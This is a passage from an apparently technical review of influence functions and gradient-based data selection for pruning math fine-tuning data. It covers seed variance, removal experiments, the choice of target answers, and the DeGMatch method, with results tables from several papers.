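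Randomness also makes it unclear what a ranking should measure. Panda and colleagues imagine two suspect examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and has no effect in the rest, so the average gain is the same. Someone who will retrain only once should probably remove the first, but someone who can retrain many times and keep the best model should remove the second.

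The f-INE paper's solution is to define influence as a statistical test of how easily the results of many training runs with an example can be told apart from the results of many runs without it. The paper shows that for training in many small steps, this test approaches one described by a single number μ, the distance between two bell curves of unit width that would be equally hard to tell apart. The f-INE algorithm estimates μ from gradients collected during one run, and its selections agreed much better across seeds. This agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because ranking examples by length would agree perfectly across seeds whether or not length had anything to do with the model's performance. More relevant to pruning, f-INE found deliberately poisoned examples in fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B.

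*Distributional Training Data Attribution* similarly defines an example's influence as the change that removing it makes to the distribution of results over training runs, whether in the average or the spread. In a small regression task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another barely shifted the average but made the predictions much less certain. A ranking by average effect would place the second point low, even though it matters to anyone who plans to train only once.

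On this view, the correlations with retraining may also be near zero because removing one example has a tiny effect, which the noise between runs hides. Suppose the removal shifts a loss by a tenth of its standard deviation between runs. It would take about 800 runs with the example and 800 without for the difference to reach twice its standard error. A correlation based on one retraining per example would then be close to zero even for a perfect estimate. The paper reports that common methods do approximate the distribution of results after one removal. But this test is easy when the distribution barely changes, because a prediction of no change would also be close.

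The paper's theoretical result is more useful, since it derives the influence formula without assuming a single minimum. The idea is to follow an example's effect through training, one step at a time. Let *r* be the shift in the parameters per unit of weight taken away from example *d*. For gradient descent on the full dataset, each step updates it by

$$r_{t+1} = (I-\eta_t H_t)\,r_t + \eta_t\nabla L(d,\theta_t).$$

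The first term is what remains of the earlier effects of giving *d* less weight, and the last is the new effect at this step. If training settles into a minimum, *r* stops changing when *Hr* = ∇*L*(*d*). Where *H* has an inverse, this gives the usual formula, *r* = *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*d*). The paper proves a version for training on random batches, in which the flat directions can keep an extra component that depends on the path training took. On a small regression task, the correlation between the step-by-step calculation and the formula reached about 0.9 late in training.

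The proof assumes that step sizes shrink suitably and that training runs long enough to converge, and ten passes through LIMO may well be too few. It also covers plain gradient descent, not Adam. Still, the result suggests fine-tuning several models with different seeds and averaging their scores. This should reduce the part of a score that is specific to one run, but it multiplies the compute needed.

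### Do high scores go to relevant examples?

Retraining a large language model many times takes a lot of compute, so several studies have instead checked whether the top-ranked examples have an obvious connection to the target. The best-known negative result comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA and tested two methods that approximate the inverse Hessian and one that omits it. They compared these with RepSim, which matches examples by the model's internal representations.

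In one test, researchers mixed 20 harmful examples into harmless data and checked whether the example ranked highest for a harmful answer was itself harmful. With 20 harmless examples, the influence methods succeeded 92.5 to 95% of the time on Llama. With 230, they succeeded 0.1 to 7.3% of the time, below the 8% expected from a random pick, while RepSim succeeded 97.7% of the time.

The influence methods did unusually well on mathematics. On simple arithmetic problems of ten types, they ranked a training problem of the same type first in 94 to 99% of cases. On a set of ten grammatical transformations, the figure was only 14 to 54%. RepSim scored 100% on both.

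Li and colleagues attribute their results to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and a weak link between changes in parameters and changes in behavior. Their evidence against pruning is weakened because they did not test EK-FAC and because their tests define the right answer by resemblance, which favors a method that measures resemblance. Recognizing a problem's type is much easier than telling a helpful solution from a harmful one of the same type, which makes the arithmetic result less encouraging for pruning.

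Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used a more careful design. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and trained one GPT-2-style model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had it. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, which is evidence that the first model learned the answers from the removed sentences. Then they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences were among those removed.

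The share of top-ten sentences that had the target pattern varied widely. It was up to 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars". For reflexives such as "himself", it was at most 30% in the largest model, although a simple word-matching search found reflexives every time. For facts, it was at most 35% in one corpus and 26% in another. Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still related to the target. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could plausibly help with "The boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects.

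Of the three approximations Sindlinger and colleagues compared, K-FAC was the most consistent and plain gradient similarity was the weakest. Correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues did not clearly help, although *Better Hessians Matter* had traced most of K-FAC's error to those eigenvalues. They trained each model with a single seed, so some of the variation may be noise.

### What happens after removal

For pruning, the most direct test is to remove the examples a method selects, retrain, and compare the result with random removal. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* to check their scores before applying them to pretraining data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic. They used EK-FAC to score each example's influence on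 50 validation questions, removed the examples with the most positive influence, and retrained five times with the data in different orders.

When Ruis and colleagues removed 2,000 examples by influence score, average accuracy was 38%, compared with 57% after random removal and 43% after removal by gradient similarity. On RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy was 74% after they removed 2,000 of 10,000 examples by influence score, compared with 82% for random removal and 80% for gradient similarity. These figures are averages of five runs, so the larger differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But they measured accuracy on the same 50 questions they had used to compute the scores. The removed examples supported the model's answers to those questions, but the effect on new questions could be much smaller.

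They also removed the *most* helpful examples, whereas pruning removes the least helpful. They describe one exception, in which they removed the most negative examples from a text corpus and retrained the small model GPT-2. The reported numbers don't fit that description. With random choice, perplexity falls from 27.40 to 24.85 as the number of examples rises from 50 to 300, which makes sense if those are the examples they *kept*. They also refer to retaining the top examples in a figure caption. The experiment therefore probably tests selection. If so, it succeeded, since perplexity was 23.32 with the 300 chosen examples and 24.85 with 300 random ones.

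In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested removal on new questions. They trained small models from scratch on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and scored the sentences for their influence on 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus) and retrained with the same initial weights and data order. For all 15 patterns and all five starting points, accuracy on held-out sentence pairs fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The median extra drop was about 12 points. Dai and colleagues caution that the scores do not necessarily predict the size of an effect.

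The result closest to pruning fine-tuning data is less favorable. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to rank the examples by their influence on abstention, the tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They took the 2.5% of examples at each end of the ranking and either deleted them, doubled their weight, or rewrote the responses while keeping the questions. They retrained from the same base model each time, with the data in a fixed order.

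Deleting the examples or giving them extra weight had weak and unstable effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Other weights did not produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting the same examples shifted abstention strongly in the intended direction, much more than rewriting random examples did. A second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, gave similar results. The table shows scores on HarmBench, a safety test where higher scores are safer. The model scored 84.1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

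| Change to the examples | Top of the ranking ("helpful") | Bottom of the ranking ("harmful") | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 82.5% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| Double the weight | 81.6% | 86.3% | 85.3% |
| Rewrite to refuse | 85.9% | 83.8% | 84.4% |
| Rewrite to comply | 41.6% | 58.4% | 63.1% |

Deleting the examples ranked as helpful had exactly the same effect as deleting those ranked as harmful. Doubling the weight of the helpful examples lowered the score, and doubling the weight of the harmful ones raised it, the reverse of what the ranking predicts. Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores find examples that matter to a behavior, even when changing their weight does little. This is useful for repairing a dataset by rewriting examples, but pruning can only delete them. Rewriting is also harder in mathematics, because each problem needs its own solution rather than a stock refusal.

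Dai and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both used EK-FAC, removed about 2.5% of the data and kept the order fixed, so none of these choices explains why only one of them found a clear effect. A more likely reason is that the grammar models learned everything from the corpus that lost the sentences, while the fine-tuned models had probably learned much of what they needed in pretraining. Pruning LIMO resembles the fine-tuning case, since its few examples mainly draw on mathematics that the model already has. Ruis and colleagues may have found large effects in their fine-tuning experiments because they removed up to a quarter of the data and used the same questions for scoring and testing.

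### Which errors matter for pruning

A pruning rule that removes a fixed number of examples uses only the order of the final scores. It could therefore choose the right examples even if every estimated effect were off by the same factor of three. The size of the scores does matter earlier, when the scores for different target answers are averaged.

Let τ(*d*) be the true gain in accuracy from removing *d*, and suppose for now that the gains simply add up. If *R** is the best set to remove and *R* is the set the scores choose, the accuracy lost to errors in the ranking is

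$$\sum_{d\in R^*\setminus R}\tau(d)\;-\sum_{d\in R\setminus R^*}\tau(d).$$

Errors in ranking do not affect pruning when the examples still fall on the correct side of the cutoff. Swapping two examples across the cutoff does little harm if their true effects are similar. The serious mistake is to score a valuable solution so low that it is removed.

A correlation over the whole ranking can be a poor measure of whether a method prunes the right examples. Suppose the task is to remove the worst 80 of 800 examples. A method that ranks those 80 correctly but reverses the order of the other 720 removes exactly the right examples, even though its rank correlation with the truth is −0.46. If it instead swaps the worst 80 with the next 80 and ranks everything else correctly, the correlation is 0.99, but it removes none of the right examples.

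The linear datamodeling score, the standard benchmark for these methods, is a correlation of this general kind. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) computes it from 100 models, each retrained on a random half of the data, by comparing the order of their predicted and actual losses. Random halves contain examples from across the ranking, so a good score provides little information about the bottom tenth.

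The removal tests leave the same gap. The clear successes come from removing examples at the top of the ranking, which shows that the scores can find examples a model depends on. Pruning removes examples at the bottom, and this did not reliably help in Luo and colleagues' experiments. One check that takes little compute is to fine-tune twice with different seeds before pruning, score the data with each model and compare the two lists of 80 examples to remove. If the lists share few more than the 8 examples expected by chance, the selection depends mostly on the seed. A large overlap would show only that the ranking is stable, and retraining would still be needed to test whether the bottom examples do any harm.

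## Choosing the answers that define help and harm

An influence score measures a training example's effect on some quantity *f*, and computing it requires the gradient of *f*. This rules out the obvious choice for pruning, accuracy on held-out math questions. Suppose a model always writes its most probable token, and at the token that decides the answer it gives the correct number a probability of 0.52 and a wrong one 0.48. If extra weight on a training example lowers 0.52 to 0.51, the answer stays correct and accuracy doesn't change. If the probability drops below 0.5, accuracy on that question jumps from 1 to 0. The gradient of accuracy is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so every training example would get a score of zero or no score at all.

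The usual substitute is the log-likelihood of a written completion *y* to the question *q*, which is the negative of the fine-tuning loss on that completion. It changes smoothly with the parameters, so it reflects even the drop from 0.52 to 0.51. A training example counts as helpful if it makes a correct completion more likely, and as harmful if it makes a wrong one more likely.

The substitute has some justification. A model that samples its tokens has a chance of answering correctly, *P*(*q*), which is the total probability of all correct completions. Unlike the accuracy of a single greedy answer, this chance has a useful gradient:

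$$\nabla\log P(q)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid q)\;\big|\;y\text{ is correct}\big].$$

The log-likelihood gradient of one correct sampled completion is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient of log *P*(*q*), but a noisy one, because it also reflects incidental choices of wording in that completion. Averaging over many samples reduces this noise. *NICE Data Selection for Instruction Tuning in LLMs with Non-differentiable Evaluation Metric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this, using a policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning, to estimate influence on the evaluation metric itself. *Data Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues) similarly estimates influence on a reinforcement-learning objective that rewards answers a program can check. Generating enough fresh answers takes a lot of compute, so its method reuses answers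 generated earlier.

### The correct set and the incorrect set

Humane and colleagues used single completions and chose questions on which fine-tuning seemed to have made a difference. They gave the 500 questions in MATH500 to Llama-3-8B-Instruct before fine-tuning on LIMO and again afterwards. Each time the model answered once with greedy decoding, which means always taking the most probable next token. Let θ be the original model, θᴸ the fine-tuned one, and Acc equal 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The two sets are

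$$C=\{q:\mathrm{Acc}(q;\theta)=0,\ \mathrm{Acc}(q;\theta^{L})=1\},$$
$$I=\{q:\mathrm{Acc}(q;\theta)=1,\ \mathrm{Acc}(q;\theta^{L})=0\}.$$

| | Right after fine-tuning | Wrong after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | Unused | Incorrect set *I* |
| **Wrong before** | Correct set *C* | Unused |

For each question in *C* or *I*, the target text is the fine-tuned model's own completion, which is a correct solution in *C* and a wrong one in *I*. The benchmark's reference solution is an alternative, but the model might never write anything like it.

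This contrast leaves out every question where the correctness of the model's answer did not change. Questions that the model got right both times could show which training examples preserve existing abilities. Without them, pruning could make the model get questions wrong that neither set covers. A better training set might help with questions that the model got wrong both times, but the model has written no correct greedy completion for them to use as a target.

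On hard benchmarks, the method would leave most questions unused. Llama's pass@1 on OlympiadBench was 5.0% before fine-tuning and 6.9% after. If greedy accuracy was similar, at most 12% of the questions can have switched between right and wrong, so at least 88% would be in neither *C* nor *I*. On AIME24 both scores were zero, so both sets would probably be empty. The method needs a benchmark that the model can partly solve, so MATH500 is a more sensible choice for an 8-billion-parameter model.

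Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, used a simpler target, the average log-likelihood of 100 randomly chosen questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly. The target includes questions the model could already solve before fine-tuning but no wrong answers, so it cannot be used to identify examples that promote particular mistakes. With this target, hard math problems had the most positive influence on math. The team then shifted the training mix toward hard math and easy code, and the AIME24 score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 10% to 20%, a gain of only three questions out of 30.

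### Chance flips and small sets

A question can enter *C* or *I* by luck. A model might have an even chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, both before and after fine-tuning. If its two greedy answers to each question behaved like independent draws, about 50 questions would land in *C* and 50 in *I*, even though fine-tuning had no effect on any of them. If fine-tuning also truly fixed 50 other questions and broke 10, half of *C* and five-sixths of *I* would be noise. Chance adds equally to both sets, so noise makes up a larger share of the smaller one, which is *I* whenever fine-tuning raises accuracy.

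Real greedy answers are not independent draws, but they can still change with the hardware and batch size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports results for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, greedy accuracy on AIME24 had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points, or nearly three questions. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost vanished. The answers vary because the two most probable tokens are often nearly tied, so a rounding error can change which one ranks first.

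One changed token can then alter everything after it. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and Zhou, 2026) compared two 16-bit formats on six models and found that 49 to 100% of prompts produced different text. Different text can still lead to the same answer, so these figures don't measure how often correctness changes. But if rounding alone can change an answer, fine-tuning can easily do so without teaching the model anything relevant to the question.

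Even with chance flips, the scores reward and penalize the right kind of text, because a lucky completion in *C* is still a correct solution and an unlucky one in *I* is still wrong. But the flips undermine the claim that *C* and *I* isolate the effects of fine-tuning. Sampling eight answers per question before fine-tuning and eight after would help. If a question entered *C* only when at most two answers were right before and at least six after, a question with an even chance of being answered correctly both times would enter by luck about 2% of the time, instead of 25%.

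But stricter rules leave fewer target answers, and Humane and colleagues do not report how many they had. If a training example's scores have a standard deviation of σ across target answers, its average over *C* has a standard error of σ/√|*C*|, which is σ/5 for 25 answers and σ/10 for 100. Training examples whose true averages differ by less than the standard error can easily be ranked in the wrong order.

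Small target sets also make overfitting more likely. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes an extreme case where an algorithm adjusts 270,679 weights, one for each training example, to lower the loss on a handful of target samples. The team held out some of the available samples for validation. The same precaution would suit *C* and *I*. One could compute the ranking from half of each set, then check whether it also separates helpful from harmful examples on the other half.

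### Wording and correct steps

The likelihood of a long solution depends on every token in it, including those that have little to do with the mathematics. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and 20 of them determine whether the answer is right. One training example raises the log-probability of each of those 20 by 0.02, which adds 0.4 to the total. Another raises the log-probability of each of the other 980 by 0.001, which adds 0.98. The second example scores more than twice as high, although it does almost nothing to make a correct answer more likely.

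Tokens that the model already predicts with near certainty have gradients close to zero, so much of the routine text hardly counts. The tokens that count appear where several continuations are plausible. Some of these are decisions about how to solve the problem, and others are choices of phrasing. Kou and colleagues broke scores down by training token and found that the most influential tokens in math solutions were logical connectors in ordinary language. Such a word may introduce a valid inference or only reflect a habit of the model that wrote the solution, and likelihood does not distinguish the two cases.

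Format can also decide whether an answer counts as correct. Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *LESSER* that many fine-tuned models did not answer in the expected format on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, when the prompt contained no worked examples. Accuracy then depended mainly on format. If something similar happened on MATH500, part of *C* would be questions the model could already solve but had answered in a format the grader rejected. Reading a sample of the "before" answers would show whether this happened.

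A better target would compare a correct and an incorrect answer to the *same* question, so that their shared wording cancels out. *ROSE* (2025) uses such a loss, which falls when a preferred answer becomes more likely relative to a rejected one. Sampling several answers per question would supply these pairs for mathematics. *C* and *I* also contrast correct and incorrect answers, but to different questions, so differences in topic and difficulty remain even after the two averages are merged.

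### Lower loss without higher accuracy

Nayak and colleagues tested how well a method's scores predict loss on the target answers and, separately, accuracy. Their main pool was about 198,000 instruction-response pairs from Tulu V2, a general collection. They chose training examples for five tasks: GSM8K, code, multilingual question answering (TyDiQA), MMLU-Pro, and a set of difficult reasoning tasks (BBH). The target sets were small, from 8 questions for GSM8K to 81 for BBH.

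Researchers compared three measures of how close a training example is to a target. LESS uses gradients, RDS+ uses hidden states, and EMBED uses a separate sentence encoder. For each measure, they ordered the pool from closest to farthest, divided it into ten groups, and fine-tuned a separate Llama-2-7B model on the top 500 examples from each group. If the measure is useful, models trained on closer groups should do better.

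LESS clearly passed this test when measured by loss on the target answers. Loss rose steadily from the closest group to the farthest, while RDS+ and EMBED showed weak or inconsistent trends. On BBH, the farthest group had the lowest loss for RDS+. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on four models and all five tasks, and the average rank correlation between group number and loss was 0.887 for LESS and 0.058 for RDS+.

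Accuracy was less predictable. Closer LESS groups gave better results on four of the five tasks with Llama-2-7B, but the trend was weaker with some newer models. When Nayak and colleagues trained only on the closest groups, EMBED beat LESS on four of the five tasks despite a much higher loss. When they divided the closest group into ten again, LESS still sorted the subgroups by loss, but the differences in task performance were small. LESS rankings may also make little difference to accuracy when pruning LIMO, whose examples are all hard math problems with long solutions and so probably resemble each other more than the groups in a general pool do.

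In a second experiment, Nayak and colleagues used each measure with the RDS+ selection rule to select 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 examples, and averaged results over three seeds. They then added four more models, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B-Base and OLMo3-7B, and a second pool. With Llama-2-7B, LESS did best on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, but RDS+ did best on GSM8K at every size. Zhang and colleagues give the GSM8K scores for four of the models. Each cell lists the scores for LESS, RDS+ and random selection, in percent.

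| Model | 1,000 examples | 5,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.2 / 22.2 / 15.0 | 21.3 / 23.0 / 16.7 | 22.6 / 24.2 / 17.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34.2 / 32.3 / 29.2 | 34.5 / 40.0 / 33.3 | 36.7 / 39.6 / 35.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 81.8 / 79.8 / 82.3 | 80.3 / 78.7 / 80.4 | 80.7 / 79.2 / 79.7 |
| OLMo3-7B | 74.2 / 75.0 / 61.5 | 73.0 / 76.4 / 28.7 | 74.6 / 76.1 / 70.0 |

RDS+ beats LESS in eight of the twelve comparisons, even though its scores barely predict loss on the target answers. Example length may be part of the reason. LESS chose shorter examples than RDS+ and EMBED, despite using the cosine, and Nayak and colleagues suspect that longer examples helped the other two as the subsets grew. Another likely reason is that the loss depends on the wording of eight reference solutions, while accuracy depends on the final answers to 1,319 new questions.

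Random selection tended to catch up at larger sizes, but not everywhere. With Llama-2-7B, LESS's lead over random selection on TyDiQA shrank from 5.2 points at 1,000 examples to 1.5 at 10,000, while on GSM8K it stayed at 4 to 5 points. With Qwen3, which already scored about 80%, random selection matched or nearly matched the best method throughout. The random selection results for OLMo3 are too unstable to interpret, with a standard deviation of 12 points across seeds at 5,000 examples.

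These experiments used reference answers as targets, whereas Humane and colleagues used the model's own right and wrong completions. Using those completions may track accuracy more closely, but they did not test this. A ten-group test on math solutions that measured both loss and pass@1 for each group would check it directly.

### When gradient features still help

Nayak and colleagues still find gradients useful. In their account, the gradient-based method LESS is the most reliable guide to loss, and it often gives the best average results when the subset is small and the selection rule picks examples for each target question in turn. The original LESS rule, which ranks examples by their highest similarity to any one target, usually did worse with the same gradients, perhaps because the examples it picked were relevant to only some of the questions.

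Grad(gradient-based) selection also helps more when the model still has room to improve on the task. With Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro, the base model did better than the fine-tuned ones, so training on examples from that pool didn't help, however they were chosen. The ranking of methods also depends on the pool. With Dolci Instruct, a newer pool with more synthetic math and code, RDS+ and EMBED often matched or beat LESS on GSM8K, code and BBH, while LESS still led on TyDiQA.

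Nayak and colleagues support the advantage at small sizes with a theorem. Under simplifying assumptions, it sets an upper bound on how much ideal selection can gain over a random draw of *B* examples. The bound's main *B*-dependent term shrinks in proportion to *B*^(−1/*d*), where *d* is the number of feature dimensions. This is consistent with an advantage that shrinks as *B* grows, but it doesn't explain how quickly the advantage shrinks in the results. LESS features have 8,192 dimensions, so going from 500 to 10,000 examples would reduce that term by less than 0.04%. Nayak and colleagues note that the features may effectively vary in far fewer dimensions, in which case the bound would fall faster.

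For LIMO, Llama-3-8B has room to improve at competition mathematics, which favors gradient-based scores. However, mild pruning keeps a large share of the data, which does not favor them.

### Targets from one benchmark, tests on another

Nayak and colleagues drew their target and test questions from the same task. Humane and colleagues took all their targets from MATH500 and then tested on five other benchmarks. A second theorem by Nayak and colleagues identifies what can go wrong. For a training subset *S*, target questions *Q* and test questions *T*, it bounds the test loss by

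$$L_T(\theta_S)\le W(S,Q)+W(Q,T)+L_S(\theta_S)+\text{sampling error}+\tilde\lambda.$$

*W* is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. *L*ₛ(θₛ) is the training loss, and λ̃ is large if no subset of the pool produces a model that does well on *S*, *Q* and *T* together. Selection can reduce the distance between *S* and *Q*, but not the distance between *Q* and *T*. The theorem helps organize the problem but doesn't provide a usable guarantee, because it assumes a different kind of loss than language models use, and the number of target questions it requires grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

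*C* and *I* make the mismatch worse because they contain questions near the limit of what this model can do, rather than a random sample of MATH500. Most GSM8K problems are easier than these questions, and nearly all AIME problems are harder. An example that helps the model solve a mid-level algebra question may be useless for both.

One remedy is to draw targets from several benchmarks. Nayak and colleagues selected data for all five tasks at once with Llama-3.2-3B, and the methods' relative performance was similar to when they selected for each task separately. For LIMO, a simple check is to build *C* and *I* from GSM8K as well and compare the two lists of 80 examples to remove. Little overlap would mean the choice of benchmark largely determines what gets cut. A large overlap would be harder to interpret, because rankings of long solutions can stay almost the same whatever the target.

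## Long solutions whose gradients look alike

Two long math solutions can have similar gradients even when the problems have little in common. If much of each gradient reflects features such as length and difficulty, much of its similarity to the target answers' gradients reflects those features too. A ranking based on that similarity then favors largely the same training examples for any choice of target questions.

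In *DeGMatch*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) found this problem in a pool of 93,733 math solutions by DeepSeek-R1, with an average length of 5,986 tokens. They wanted to pick 10,000 solutions for fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model toward one of five targets: AIME, AMC, MATH500, HMMT (a university-run contest for high-school students) and Gaokao (China's college entrance exam). They described each target with 50 reference problems from outside the test sets, each with a correct R1 solution.

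### How much the gradients share

Lee and colleagues used the same model to compute gradients for 4,000 examples from each of three kinds of data. They averaged the gradients within each kind, then measured how much of the gradients' squared length lay along that average.

| Data | Median answer length | Energy in the mean direction | Average cosine with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 33 tokens | 1.6% | −0.02 |
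| Short math solutions | 159 tokens | 10.0% | 0.40 |
| R1 math solutions | 4,826 tokens | 43.8% | 0.71 |

Subject matter cannot explain the whole difference, because the short solutions are also mathematics. To isolate the effect of length, Lee and colleagues truncated the same R1 solutions to 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. The share of energy in the mean direction rose from 3% to 17% to 42%, and reached 46% for the full solutions.

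Averaging over tokens could produce this pattern. Suppose each token's gradient is a shared part of length *s* plus independent noise of length σ. Averaging over *T* tokens keeps the shared part but divides the squared length of the noise by *T*, so the shared part's fraction of the energy is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2/T}.$$

If the noise is 100 times as long as the shared part, this gives shares of 2.5% at 256 tokens, 9% at 1,024 and 29% at 4,096. The measured shares rise faster but follow the same general pattern. Xia and colleagues proposed a similar model for the tokens of a single text, though they doubt that the noise is independent, because the tokens in a text are related.

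Subtracting the mean still leaves a lot of common structure. Among 30,000 candidates for the AIME target, 50 directions out of 16,384 accounted for 87% of the remaining variation. A solution's position along the strongest direction correlated at 0.86 with its gradient norm, and its position along the second strongest correlated at 0.66 with its number of tokens. Neither position correlated above 0.22 with whether the problem was algebra, geometry or from an olympiad.

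### Rankings that barely depend on the target

To test whether this structure affected the ranking, Lee and colleagues replaced each AIME reference with a solution to a different kind of math problem. They matched the replacements to the originals in length and in the probability the model assigned them, but chose them from outside the 30,000 problems most similar to AIME. They then ranked those 30,000 candidates against both sets of references.

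The two rankings had a correlation of 0.86. Subtracting the mean gradient barely changed it (0.87), but also removing the 50 strongest directions cut it to 0.28. Removing 50 random directions had almost no effect, and neither did removing the 51st to 100th strongest. Lee and colleagues also used regression to remove the effects of solution length, likelihood and gradient length. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.79, so the shared structure involves more than these three properties.

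LESS had a similar problem even though it compares gradients by their cosine. When it selected 10,000 solutions for each target, the selections for two different targets shared about 7,800 on average, whereas two random selections would share about 1,070. RDS+'s selections varied more with the target and shared about 3,200.

A ranking that doesn't depend on the target may still be useful. The replacement references were still math problems, and some solutions may be good training examples for almost any kind of mathematics. A strong response to the target also doesn't guarantee good results. TAROT, which matches the distributions of training and target gradients, had the smallest overlap between the data selected for different targets, but its models did worse than models trained on the longest solutions. If a gradient ranking mostly reflects length and difficulty, much simpler rules may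 do the same job with less compute.

### Removing the shared directions

DeGMatch, the selection method that Lee and colleagues built to correct the problem, has four steps:

1. **Filter for relevance.** A separate model turns each problem statement into a vector. DeGMatch then cycles through the 50 references, as RDS+ does, until it has 30,000 candidates.
2. **Center the gradients.** For each candidate, compute the gradient *g* of the average loss per token, using the model before fine-tuning, and compress it to 16,384 numbers. Subtract the candidates' mean gradient μ from every candidate and reference gradient.
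3. **Remove the strongest directions.** Find the 50 directions along which the centered candidate gradients vary most, and make them the columns of a matrix *U*. The corrected gradient is

$$\tilde g=(I-UU^\top)(g-\mu).$$

4. **Match.** Let *d* be the candidate's average cosine with the five most similar reference gradients, and *m* the length of the part of its gradient that lies in the space spanned by the references. Rank the candidates by *d* × *m* and keep the top 10,000.

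The correction affects only the choice of examples, and training then uses their ordinary gradients.

For example, suppose gradients have two components and the pool contains four solutions. The mean gradient is (0, 10), and the centered gradients vary most along the first component.

| Solution | Gradient | After centering | After removing the strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: long, counting | (2, 11) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
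| B: long, geometry | (2, 9) | (2, −1) | (0, −1) |
| C: short, counting | (−2, 11) | (−2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| D: short, geometry | (−2, 9) | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) |

Two long reference solutions, one on counting and one on geometry, have the gradients (4, 11) and (4, 9). With the raw gradients, the candidates rank B, A, C, D for both references. Centering turns the reference gradients into (4, 1) and (4, −1). This puts A first for counting and B first for geometry, but these two long candidates still take the top two places for both references. Removing the strongest direction leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The counting reference then has a cosine of 1 with A and C and −1 with B and D, and the signs are reversed for the geometry reference.

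Real gradients do not separate this neatly, so the correction also discards some information about the target. To test this, Lee and colleagues ranked the candidates using only ten references at a time and tried to identify the target from the ranking. They succeeded 56% of the time using only the 50 strongest directions and 71% of the time with those directions removed. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

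### Accuracy with 10,000 solutions

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the model on each selection for five epochs and averaged its accuracy over eight math benchmarks.

| Training data | Average accuracy | Tokens per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random solutions | 55.0% | 60.3 million |
| 10,000 chosen by LESS | 57.0% | 70.6 million |
| 10,000 chosen by RDS+ | 58.2% | 85.2 million |
| 10,000 longest solutions | 58.7% | 142.3 million |
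| All 93,733 solutions | 58.8% | 561.2 million |
| 10,000 chosen by DeGMatch | 60.7% | 86.9 million |

The comparison with the full dataset is loose because the full-dataset model trained for three epochs with a different learning rate and batch size. LESS, RDS+ and DeGMatch chose a separate training set for each target, so each method's average combines results from five specialized models. The random and longest selections each produced a single model for all eight benchmarks.

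Each selection had only one training run, with the same seed, so the differences could partly be noise. One reason to suspect this is that DeGMatch's lead varied unevenly with the number of examples. On the three AIME exams from 2024 to 2026, it beat choosing the longest solutions by 2.5 points with 1,000 examples, 0.3 with 3,000, 0.2 with 5,000, 1.8 with 10,000 and 0.1 with 15,000. Its score also fell from 41.4% to 39.7% between 10,000 and 15,000 examples. The added solutions may have been harmful, but variation between runs could easily explain the drop.

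Length also complicates the comparison, because 10,000 solutions chosen by DeGMatch contain 44% more tokens than 10,000 random ones. Lee and colleagues addressed this in a smaller test with 3,000 solutions. Random solutions from the whole pool gave 30.0% on the three AIME exams. Random solutions from the filtered candidates, matched in length to DeGMatch's selection, gave 33.7%, and DeGMatch gave 34.8%. So the relevance filter and longer solutions produced about three-quarters of the gain over random selection without using gradients. Length alone doesn't explain DeGMatch's results, though, because in the main test it beat selecting the longest solutions with 39% fewer tokens.

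The correction made a modest difference. With 3,000 solutions, matching on raw gradients averaged 44.9% on the AIME exams and AMC23. Centering raised this to 45.3%, removing 50 directions to 45.9%, and including the length *m* in the score to 46.5%. Removing 50 directions also did better on the AIME exams than removing 0, 10, 25 or 100, but the highest and lowest averages were only 0.8 points apart. The evidence that shared directions dominate the ranking is therefore much stronger than the evidence that removing them improves accuracy.

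### Averaging or summing the loss

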